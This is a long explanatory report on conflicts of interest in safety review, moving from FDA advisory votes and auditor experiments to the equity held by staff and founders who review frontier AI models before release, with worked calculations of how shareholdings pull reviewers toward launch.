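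Merck's board also commissioned a 20-month review by a law firm, which concluded that senior management had acted with integrity. A special committee of directors published the results in September 2006. The Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* quoted a securities lawyer, not involved in the litigation, who said the conclusion "cannot possibly be surprising" because the company had paid for it. The director who led the committee said the main question was whether senior people had knowingly put patients at risk when they should not have. That question leaves out the kind of influence that worries people who write conflict rules, where someone comes to believe the convenient explanation without noticing why.

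### Votes on FDA advisory committees

FDA advisory committees are panels of outside specialists who advise the agency on questions such as whether to approve a drug. They offer a better test than a single trial because many experts vote on many drugs. Unlike trial monitors, they usually meet in public after a trial has ended, so researchers can compare each member's vote with the interests they declared.

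In February 2005, a panel voted 17 to 15 to allow Vioxx back on the market. Harris and Berenson (2005), in the *New York Times* article *10 Voters on Panel Backing Pain Pills Had Industry Ties*, reported that 10 of the 32 members had recently consulted for companies that made this type of painkiller. Those 10 voted 9 to 1 for Vioxx, while the other 22 voted 14 to 8 against it, so without the 10 the panel would have advised against the drug's return. Some of these consulting ties were with Merck's competitors, which also had an interest in a favorable view of the whole class of drugs.

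That panel may have been exceptional. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members recused themselves. The most common conflicts were consulting, research grants and investments, and about 30% of the investments were worth more than $25,000. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group often critical of the drug industry. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported that critics cited the study as a sign of a cozy relationship between the FDA and drug companies.

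But the link with voting was weak. When the researchers excluded members with conflicts, the result became less favorable to the drug in most meetings, but this never changed which side had the majority. A stake may therefore shift some votes without often changing the outcome, because most committee decisions are not as close as the one on Vioxx in 2005. The study mixed stock, fees and grants, so it provides little evidence about stock alone.

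In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed the votes and declared interests of about 1,400 members who served on the committees of FDA's drug center between 1997 and 2011. On average, a member had about a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor. Members whose only financial ties were to the sponsor had about a 63% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for a competitor had about an 84% chance. Their odds of voting for the sponsor were about five times as high as those of members without such a tie.

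Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias toward the sponsor, although they may well have received more industry money in total. This is hard to explain if any payment from a drug company makes an expert lenient. Their interests may partly cancel out, because a vote that pleases one client may hurt another. Or several companies may hire the most respected experts for what they know, while a single company hires other people because they like its product.

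Both studies have this selection problem. Suppose a cardiologist concludes from early research that a new drug works. The company invites her to join its advisory board, and three years later she votes for the drug at an FDA meeting. Her vote would add to the correlation between fees and favorable votes even if she would have voted the same way without the fee. The problem is particularly serious for the 84% figure, since companies presumably choose their advisory boards with some care. To separate selection from the influence of the money, someone would have to compare the same experts' views before and after they were hired.

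Selection could also bias the studies in the opposite direction, making them underestimate the influence of money. FDA screens members before a meeting and may exclude those with the largest financial interests, so the votes are mainly evidence about the modest stakes that FDA allowed.

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) later combined the voting studies with similar ones. It found that advisory committee reports were about 20% more likely to be favorable when the experts had financial conflicts. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1% less likely to 45% more likely, so the data are just compatible with no effect. Across all four types of document pooled together, the figure was 26% and the interval excluded zero. These results are also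 associations, so the selection problem remains.

### Company-funded trials

Far more research exists on who pays for a study than on who reviews it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with others. It was done for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies had favorable efficacy results 27% more often and favorable conclusions 34% more often.

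This evidence is about sponsorship, not personal shares or fees, and sponsorship combines a company's money with its control of the study. A company may run large trials only on drugs it already expects to work, compare a drug with a weak rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Company-sponsored studies were somewhat better at blinding, and the reviewers found no sign that they were generally worse on the usual measures of quality. So most of the effect may come from decisions made before anyone interprets the data.

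One finding does concern interpretation, which is closer to a safety reviewer's work because the reviewer already has the results and has to say what they mean. In company-sponsored studies, the conclusions were less likely to agree with the results. But a company can edit the text or choose the author, so the difference does not isolate the effect of money on an individual's judgment.

### Experiments with auditors

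Experiments can rule out selection by assigning the interest at random. Decision researchers Don Moore and Max Bazerman did this with auditors. Company auditors have a problem much like a trial monitor's, because they judge a company's accounts and are usually paid by that company.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 professional auditors judged whether the accounts in five cases followed the rules. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they had been hired by an outside party doing business with the company. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts. The groups were assigned at random, so the difference could not come from companies picking sympathetic auditors.

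The participants had no real client to please and nothing to lose by being strict, so an imagined relationship was enough to affect their judgment. The experiment therefore resembles employment more than stock or fees. It doesn't show how much more a real salary or a large shareholding would influence someone. Auditors might also be more careful with real accounts, when they could lose their license or reputation over a mistake.

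The same researchers had students read identical information about the sale of a fictional company, with some acting as auditors for the buyer and others for the seller. They then asked for the students' private estimates of the company's true value and paid them more the closer they came to the view of impartial experts. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyer's. The students were no longer trying to please anyone and would have earned more by being neutral, so they had most likely come to believe figures that suited their side.

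A financial stake seems to bias people mainly while they are reading, by influencing which facts they notice and how much weight they give them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of participants read the documents from a lawsuit about a road accident and guess what a judge would award. One participant acted for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. Their guesses were about $18,500 apart when they knew their roles before reading, but only about $7,000 apart when they learned them afterwards.

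This supports the National Academies committee's point that an interest can influence people without them knowing it. It also suggests that telling reviewers to be objective after they have read the evidence may come too late. A reviewer who already owns shares when the test results arrive is in the same position as the participants who knew their roles from the start.

### What applies to trial monitors and to AI employees

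These findings have not been checked on trial monitors. Since 2013, companies have had to report many of their payments to US physicians to a public federal database, so a researcher could look up what a sponsor paid the doctors on its monitoring committee. That would show how often monitors have ties, but not whether the ties change their advice. No published study seems to link payments to monitors with their recommendations. Such a study would be difficult because interim data are confidential and most committees advise continuing at nearly every meeting. A researcher would need hundreds of trials to find enough cases where a reasonable committee might have stopped the trial and did not.

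There also seems to be no study that measures whether equity changes safety judgments at AI developers. The FDA studies needed records of how each person voted and what they owned, and such records are not public for any of these companies. Even with access, researchers would have few release decisions to analyze, and reviewers at the same company would mostly hold the same kind of stake.

The case for expecting some effect is still fairly strong. An employee with equity in one developer resembles the FDA advisers whose only ties were to the sponsor, and has no competing client to balance the interest. Employees also have a salary, colleagues and a career at the company. The auditor experiments suggest that such ties can affect judgment without any shares, so removing equity would remove only part of the conflict. The evidence for a separate effect of stock is weaker, because the largest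 effect in the FDA votes was for advisory board membership and the experiments did not use stock.

The size of the effect is much less certain. FDA advisers mostly had modest interests in companies that did not employ them, so a large equity grant might influence an employee more strongly. But the influence may not grow in proportion to the money, since imagining a client was enough to change the auditors' answers. Pham-Kanter's 11-point difference is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect on an AI company's staff.

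Selection could also work differently at AI companies. People who think a company's models are too dangerous to release may not join it, or may leave, which would make the remaining reviewers more lenient whether or not they owned shares. But some people take safety jobs because they are worried about the models, and they may be stricter than outside experts. Equity might then bring their decisions closer to those of outside experts, and a simple comparison of the two groups would miss its effect.

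Researchers could adapt the auditor experiment by giving AI safety staff the same fictional test report and randomly telling some that it came from their own employer and others that it came from a competitor. If the first group more often judged the model safe enough to release, selection could not explain the difference. To separate the effect of equity from that of loyalty, the researchers would also need to compare staff who had large holdings with similar colleagues who had already sold theirs.

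## Who reviews frontier models before release, and what do they own?

Developers choose their own employees and executives to review most frontier models before release. Most of these reviewers' holdings are undisclosed. The main exception is Anthropic, which published its founders' shareholdings in October 2026 and went public a month later. Some of those founders have made decisions about its model releases.

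### The reviewers at six developers

Developers often revise their safety frameworks, so each entry below carries the date of the version it describes.

| Company | Who reviews | Recommend or decide? | Named in public? | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of staff | Recommends to the company's leadership | Head of safety is; SAG membership unclear | April 2025, still in use in September 2026 |
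| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Decide together | Yes | October 2024, since revised |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Decide whether the safety case is adequate | Chairs are | February 2025 |
| Meta | A leadership team | Decides | Unclear | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates; also a Deployment Safety Board shared with OpenAI | Decide | Unclear | February 2025 for the officers, 2023 for the board |
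| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | Unclear | Unclear | August 2025 |

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated tests on every frontier model the company plans to release and compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a danger threshold. The SAG then concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs closer study, such as a laboratory experiment or a test by outside experts.

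A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The SAG reads a second report on those safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on all its recommendations, but the SAG has the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case, such as an upgrade to an existing model.

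This leaves the group a lot of discretion. The scores are only indicative, and the SAG bases its conclusion on all the evidence, including its own view of how reliable the tests are. A member who would gain from a launch could sincerely conclude that a worrying score came from a flawed test. In a drug trial, however, the threshold for stopping early because of benefit is written into the plan before the first results come in.

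The SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. Whoever judges the overall risk is deciding on a change that would probably save the company money and help it sell the model.

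OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable for a company, but it slightly favors release, whatever the members own. OpenAI also promises to document the group's reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. A colleague could therefore notice a pattern of convenient conclusions, although that colleague may well own equity too.

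In 2025 OpenAI wrote that none of its models had reached the Critical level and that it expected to update its framework before one did. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached Critical in hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical, and still linked to the 2025 framework. So the reviewers were judging OpenAI's first Critical model under rules it had already decided to replace.

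In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a required safety review between the stages of a model's development. It said that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them. This wording is looser than the 2025 text, under which every covered model's test report goes to the SAG. But the document is a general explanation for the public, so the SAG's role may not have shrunk.

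According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided its work among other teams. The team sat below the SAG and assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat, in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), that the research leads for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can dissolve a team but keep its staff and duties. Either way, managers can reorganize the people who test the models, whereas a clinical trial sponsor could not do this to an independent monitoring committee without drawing a regulator's attention.

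### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives much of the responsibility to a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company carries out the policy. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive read staff reports, collected comments on them, and together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

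When Anthropic published that version, it named Jared Kaplan as the Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan is a co-founder, as are his predecessor in the role, Sam McCandlish, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kaplan was still chief science officer in October 2026, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares*, but it is unclear whether he was still the Responsible Scaling Officer.

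A founder in the post has the advantage of being able to say no to the chief executive more easily. An ordinary employee who advises against a launch may worry about a promotion or the next reorganization, but Kaplan has much less to fear. Just before the company's listing, Anthropic gave its seven founders joint control of a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. The disadvantage is that the founders own far more of the company than anyone else who might do the job.

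### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, divides model review among several committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed three examples of bodies that might review a model once it had become dangerous enough to need a response: the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025, and Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King.

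If a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google DeepMind could make it generally available only after the appropriate body found its safety case adequate. This gives the councils more formal power than the SAG, because release requires their approval. But the councils' leaders are senior managers of the laboratory that built the model.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave a leadership team the power to approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Microsoft's framework, published that month, left the decision to executive officers or their delegates. At both companies, the reviewers were largely the same people who were responsible for the business, so advice and decision were less separate than at OpenAI, or not separate at all.

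In October 2023, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft, that approved either company's decisions to deploy models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. Each company's models came before the other's staff, but Microsoft also stood to gain from the release of OpenAI's models, because it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building products on them. The two companies rewrote their partnership in 2025, and it is unclear whether the board still meets.

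xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX. In its risk management framework of August 2025 it planned to assign an employee to each major risk, such as help with biological weapons. An owner for each risk makes it clear whom to blame. It does not by itself create anyone whose main duty is to question a launch.

### Rules on what the reviewers own

FDA and the NIH institutes want a monitor's finances disclosed before the monitor sees any data. AI developers' frameworks mostly concern the model. OpenAI, for example, lists four things for the SAG to weigh when it judges a model's safeguards, none of which concerns the SAG's members: how capable the model is, how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose.

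It is unclear whether any of the six companies has a written rule on what its safety reviewers may own. Such a rule could be outside the safety framework, in a code of conduct, an employment contract or a policy on share dealing. General codes of conduct are unlikely to limit reviewers' shares in their own company, however, because they usually restrict investments in competitors and suppliers and treat shares in the employer as an ordinary part of pay. Trial rules, by contrast, focus most on shares in the company whose product is being tested.

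### The holdings of Anthropic's founders

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies must file before they sell shares on a stock exchange. The shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic had sold them for $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

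The prospectus lists the shares held by directors and top executives, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* compares their holdings before and after the sale. Kaplan had 242.4 million shares beforehand and planned to keep 239.0 million. Amodei had 240.6 million and planned to keep 237.3 million. The other five founders own about as much, so the Responsible Scaling Officer's stake is similar whichever founder holds the post.

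At the $83 offer price, Kaplan's remaining stake was worth about $19.8 billion and Amodei's about $19.7 billion. The first trade added about $6.8 billion to each. These figures treat their options as shares, which overstates each stake by less than 1%. They also leave out any options and stock units that vest more than 60 days after September 30, which the table excludes.

Before the listing, these stakes were harder to value. The best guide was the $58.90 per share, adjusted for a later split, that investors had paid in a funding round that spring. Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder's holding was worth around $14 billion at that price. This was only a rough guide, because those investors had bought preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. The difference between $58.90 and $111.50 shows how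 badly a monitoring board could misjudge the value of unlisted equity when applying a dollar limit.

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* reports that the pledge is not legally binding. If Kaplan keeps his pledge, he will still have almost $4 billion at the offer price. The planned donation probably weakens his personal motive, since he won't spend that money on himself. But someone who wants to fund a cause also wants the donation to be large, and under the trial rules a person's shares count until that person no longer owns them.

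The founders cannot sell their stakes quickly either. Each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at $83 a share, or 1.4% of what they had. They may have to wait up to 365 days to sell much more, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors like these restrictions, called lock-ups, because they stop insiders from selling too many shares at once. But a lock-up also means that an officer who reviews a model next summer will have a large stake in the company, even if they want to sell.

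On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. The founders' special share helps them keep this promise, because public shareholders cannot outvote them if a delay lowers the share price. But it doesn't remove the founders' own financial interest in the price, and they hold larger personal stakes than nearly all the people they can outvote.

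### The equity of Anthropic's other staff

Safety staff who are not founders also received equity, but the prospectus table does not list them individually. The people who test whether models can help with weapons, or who write the reports the Responsible Scaling Officer relies on, may hold equity worth a few thousand dollars or many millions. An average would be misleading because early employees received shares when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its present value.

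Anthropic published the terms on which staff can sell their shares. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

Suppose an employee has 10,000 vested shares, worth $830,000 at the offer price. She could sell 1,000 on the first day for $83,000, or more if the price was above the offer. She would still hold $747,000 of Anthropic stock, possibly until mid-May 2027. If she reviewed a model in the meantime, she would have the same financial interest in the launch as a colleague with no plans to sell.

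Before November, staff depended on occasional tender offers to sell their shares, and a reviewer who wanted to avoid a conflict might have found no buyer. Now that the company is listed, any employee can sell vested shares on any trading day once the lock-ups end, subject to its insider trading rules. Those rules will matter more for safety reviewers than for most colleagues, because reviewers may know that a model has failed a test before investors do.

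### What OpenAI has and has not made public

OpenAI has not published a comparable list. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so only the regulator can see the filing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while people were so worried about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Until OpenAI files a public prospectus, outsiders have to rely on testimony and press reports to work out what its leaders own.

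Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The company said at the time that his only interest was a small, indirect one through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. If that is still true, Altman, who makes the final decision on releases, has much less direct financial interest in them than his staff do. But OpenAI's success adds to his reputation and influence, and he has invested in companies that do business with the AI industry.

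For years, OpenAI gave its staff equity in the form of profit rights. In October 2025 it reorganized into a company with ordinary shares. Staff can sell some of their equity when OpenAI arranges a sale. ETV Bharat reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had recently bought back almost $7 billion in shares, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. The total shows that staff equity can be worth real money before a listing, but not how much any safety reviewer sold or still has.

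In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, who would lead its assessment of catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Most people would be reluctant to lose that salary, but it would not depend on when the next model came out, so it resembles a trial monitor's fee. The value of the equity, however, would depend partly on sales of the company's models, including those the head of preparedness had assessed.

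### Reviewers at Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft have been listed for many years, and SpaceX listed in June 2026. They generally pay staff partly in stock units, and employees can usually sell the shares on the open market once the units vest. US law requires listed companies to publish the holdings of their directors and top executives, but not those of most employees, so a member of a Google DeepMind council may own a great deal of Alphabet stock without anyone outside the company knowing.

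A single model usually matters less to these reviewers' savings, partly because their employers are larger. If delaying a model took $30 billion off the value of a company worth $3 trillion, an employee with $500,000 in shares would lose 1%, or $5,000. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, including staff options and stock units, so the same employee there would lose 2%, or $10,000.

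That gap is smaller than one might expect, and size explains only part of it. Alphabet also earns money from search, advertising and video, Microsoft from office software, and SpaceX from rockets and satellites. Customers would keep paying for those if a model arrived three months late. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from its models, so the same delay would probably cost it a larger share of its value. Now that Anthropic is listed, it is more useful to distinguish companies by how much of their income depends on their next model than by whether they trade on a stock exchange.

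An AI product can move the share price of even a diversified company. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Google's new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. An employee with $500,000 in Alphabet shares would have lost nearly $40,000 on paper. The fall reflected investors' fear that Google was losing ground to competitors, and a delayed release could provoke the same fear.

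Some of these companies also own part of their competitors. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and both Alphabet and Microsoft bought more shares in a private sale at the time of the listing. A Google DeepMind reviewer who owns Alphabet shares therefore has a small indirect interest in Anthropic's models as well as Google's. These interests partly offset each other because a delay at Google might help Anthropic, but Google's business would almost always matter more to the reviewer.

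### The trial thresholds applied

At $83 a share, 61 Anthropic shares exceed the $5,000 limit that NIAID and NHLBI use for monitors. Kaplan's stake was worth almost four million times the limit. The employee in the earlier example would still hold about 150 times the limit after selling all she could on the first day.

FDA's reporting rule for investigators is more generous, but not by enough to make a difference here. Its limit for a listed company is $50,000, which 603 Anthropic shares exceed at the offer price. Any equity in an unlisted company counts, so if the rule had applied to AI, ten shares owned by an outside researcher who tested Anthropic's models in October 2026 would have been reportable. By the end of November, the same ten shares would have been far below the limit, though the only change was that they now had a public price and would become easier to sell.

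OpenAI is still not publicly traded, so an outside researcher with any equity in it would exceed that threshold, but its staff would be exempt.

EMA's guideline excludes the sponsor's employees whatever they own, so the amounts would be irrelevant. Even Altman, who said he had no equity, would be ineligible.

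## How strong is the pull of equity on a release decision?

No published study seems to have measured how equity affects safety judgments at AI companies, but simple arithmetic shows the direction and rough size of the incentive. The company, model and numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

### A reviewer with $5 million of equity

Suppose a safety reviewer owns $5 million of her employer's shares. Delaying a new model would cut the company's value by 2%, because some customers would go to a competitor. Releasing it now carries a 0.5% chance of a serious accident that would cut the company's value by 60%.

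If the company delays, she loses 2% of her $5 million, or $100,000. If it releases, she has a 1-in-200 chance of losing $3 million, which is an average loss of $15,000. Her net gain from release is the difference:

$5,000,000 × (0.02 − 0.005 × 0.6) = $85,000

For a trial monitor whose shares are at the $5,000 limit, the same calculation gives $85.

The reviewer can expect to gain financially from delay only if the chance of an accident exceeds the cost of delay divided by the cost of the accident, 0.02 / 0.6, or about 3.3%. This threshold is the same for any number of shares, so a colleague with $50,000 would face it too, with much less money at stake. Most people would find a 3% chance of a serious accident alarming, but both women could still expect to gain financially from release at that risk.

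The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Reviewer's net gain from release | Break-even chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $85,000 | 3.3% |
| Delay costs 0.2% of the company's value | −$5,000 | 0.3% |
| Delay costs 8% | $385,000 | 13.3% |
| Chance of an accident is 2% | $40,000 | 3.3% |
| Accident destroys the company | $75,000 | 2% |
| She holds $5 million of options, not shares | $375,000 | 8% |

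The cost of delay makes the most difference. At a 0.5% risk of an accident, her shares give her a financial reason to delay if the delay costs less than 0.3% of the company's value. Holding back one of several models for a few weeks could easily cost less than that. Falling a year behind a competitor could cost far more than 2%. So equity probably does little harm when reviewers are considering a short delay, and the most harm when a model needs months of extra work.

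The last row assumes that the reviewer can buy shares at $75 when they trade at $100, so each option is worth $25 if exercised now. A 2% fall in the share price takes $2 off that, or 8%. A 25% fall makes the option worthless, so she loses no more from a 60% fall. Options therefore magnify the percentage loss from a delay and limit the loss from a disaster. The calculation ignores the value that options would keep from the chance of a recovery. A company that wanted its reviewers to worry about accidents would do better to give them shares.

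### What the sum leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is harm to people outside the company. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders gain $17 billion on average from release. With a 0.5% chance of an accident, the average harm to everyone else would exceed that gain if the accident did more than $3.4 trillion of damage, which a severe pandemic could do. But the reviewer's own average gain would be $85,000 whether the damage was $10 billion or $10 trillion, as long as the shares fell by 60%. The calculation also omits the benefit to people who would get a useful model sooner, which counts in favor of release.

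Anthropic's 335-page prospectus spends 93 pages on risks that could hurt investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had little to say about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus focuses on investors because the law requires companies to tell them what could hurt their investment. But Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' interests against those of other people its conduct materially affects. So a reviewer there has a duty to people whose losses may never affect the share price.

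Boston 25 News also quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage Anthropic's business. A reviewer can do little about this risk, because a competitor's accident would lower the value of her shares whether or not her own company delayed a release. An accident with her company's model would also hurt competitors' shareholders, but she has no financial reason to care about them.

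Accounting for some of the other omissions would strengthen the pull toward release. If the reviewer also has $3 million of unvested shares, she stands to gain $136,000 from release. She would lose those shares if she resigned or the company fired her, which gives her another reason to avoid a fight over a launch.

When she can sell also matters. If a tender offer or listing is a month away, a delay could lower the price or postpone a sale she may have waited years for. Suppose she sells half her stake after the release and before any accident comes to light. A delay would have reduced the value of all her shares, but an accident would reduce the value of only the half she kept, so the break-even chance doubles to 6.7%.

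After their first-day sale, Anthropic's staff can sell another 35% of their shares once the first quarterly results are out, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, or 60 days for many of them. This makes it hard for a reviewer to sell quickly after seeing a bad test result, but a reviewer with a sale planned for June still has a reason to want a successful launch in May.

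Her salary and career also depend on the company. If she earns $500,000, and opposing the launch adds 10 percentage points to her chance of losing the job and a year's pay, her expected cost is $50,000. That is more than half as much as the pull of her shares, and she would face it even if she owned none. Loyalty to the people who built the model is harder to measure in dollars, but the auditor experiments suggest that it can change a person's judgment even when no money is involved.

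### Why share prices do not settle the size

The 2% in the example is a guess, and an event study could replace it with an estimate. Researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved that day without the news, based on how the whole market moved, and treat any difference from the actual price change as the effect of the news. No published event study seems to measure how a frontier developer's shares respond when it delays a model.

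The pull of equity on a release decision would have been difficult to measure before November 2026, because the companies that depended most on their models had no daily share price. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first publicly traded frontier AI company and predicts that its stock will become a benchmark for the industry.

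Anthropic's first two days of trading show how much noise researchers would have to remove. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The next day they fell about another 9%, to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That fall is more than four times the cost of delay in the example. MarketWatch also warned that the billions of shares insiders cannot yet sell could push down the price over the next year. Up to 1.7 billion of them may come onto the market just after the company's annual results, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. If Anthropic delayed a model that week, nobody could tell how much of any fall was due to the delay.

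A single delay would therefore be weak evidence. If the shares normally moved about 4% a day for unrelated reasons, researchers would need to average about 16 delays to bring the random error down to 1%, just enough to detect a 2% effect. Companies also tend to announce a delay along with its cause, so a fall in the share price might reflect investors' alarm at a dangerous model, and the price could have fallen even further if the company had released it.

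### The case that equity rewards caution

There is a serious argument for paying safety reviewers in equity. If an accident wiped out the company, a salaried reviewer would lose her job, but someone with her skills could soon find another. A reviewer with most of her savings in the company would lose those too, so she has more reason to look for unlikely disasters that others would prefer to ignore. Her shares may also be worth more in ten years if the company is known for safe models, a reputation that a rushed launch could damage.

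Restrictions on selling shares make this argument stronger. If Anthropic's founders release a model this winter and it causes a disaster in the spring, most of their wealth will still be in the company because of the lock-up.

The simple sum also understates how much people dislike large losses, because it counts losing $3 million as exactly 30 times as bad as losing $100,000. It would be worse than that for someone with all her savings in the company, who might lose her house or her retirement. Economists often assume that losing half of what you have hurts equally at any level of wealth. Under that assumption, the break-even chance falls from 3.3% to about 2.2%. With a much stronger dislike of risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of three), it falls to about 0.8%. So even a very cautious shareholder with everything in the company would gain from release at the 0.5% risk in the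 example.

Equity can also make someone more independent. A reviewer who has already sold $2 million of shares can afford to resign over a bad decision, while a colleague with a mortgage and no savings may keep quiet. Owning shares also does not stop people from believing in caution. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with a departing colleague that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger's holdings are not public, but Anthropic staff generally receive equity.

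Equity does discourage a company from destroying itself, as the argument says, but shareholders can't lose more than they own. In the table, the break-even chance for an accident that destroys the company is still 2%, because the reviewer loses the same $5 million whether the accident kills nobody or a million people. Equity is therefore a poor safeguard against a rare catastrophe, or against misuse that investigators never connect with a particular model. It works better against accidents that are frequent and easy to trace to the company, such as a model deleting customers' files.

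### The staff revolt at OpenAI

The best-known clash between AI company staff and a board happened while many employees were waiting to sell shares. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. He returned within the week, and most of the directors left.

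At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after his return. Employees therefore had a strong financial reason to want him back.

They had other reasons too. The board had given them almost no explanation, many of them admired Altman, and they feared the company would fall apart. Microsoft had also said it would match their pay, so leaving might have cost them less than it seemed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. He already had a stake before he changed his mind, so the stake alone cannot explain the change.

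The revolt is weak evidence of how heavily each person weighed money. It is hard to tell whether employees with larger stakes were more likely to sign, because more than 90% signed, leaving few non-signers for comparison, and the size of each person's stake is not public. The staff were also not deciding whether a model was safe, and the board had not said that it dismissed Altman over such a decision.

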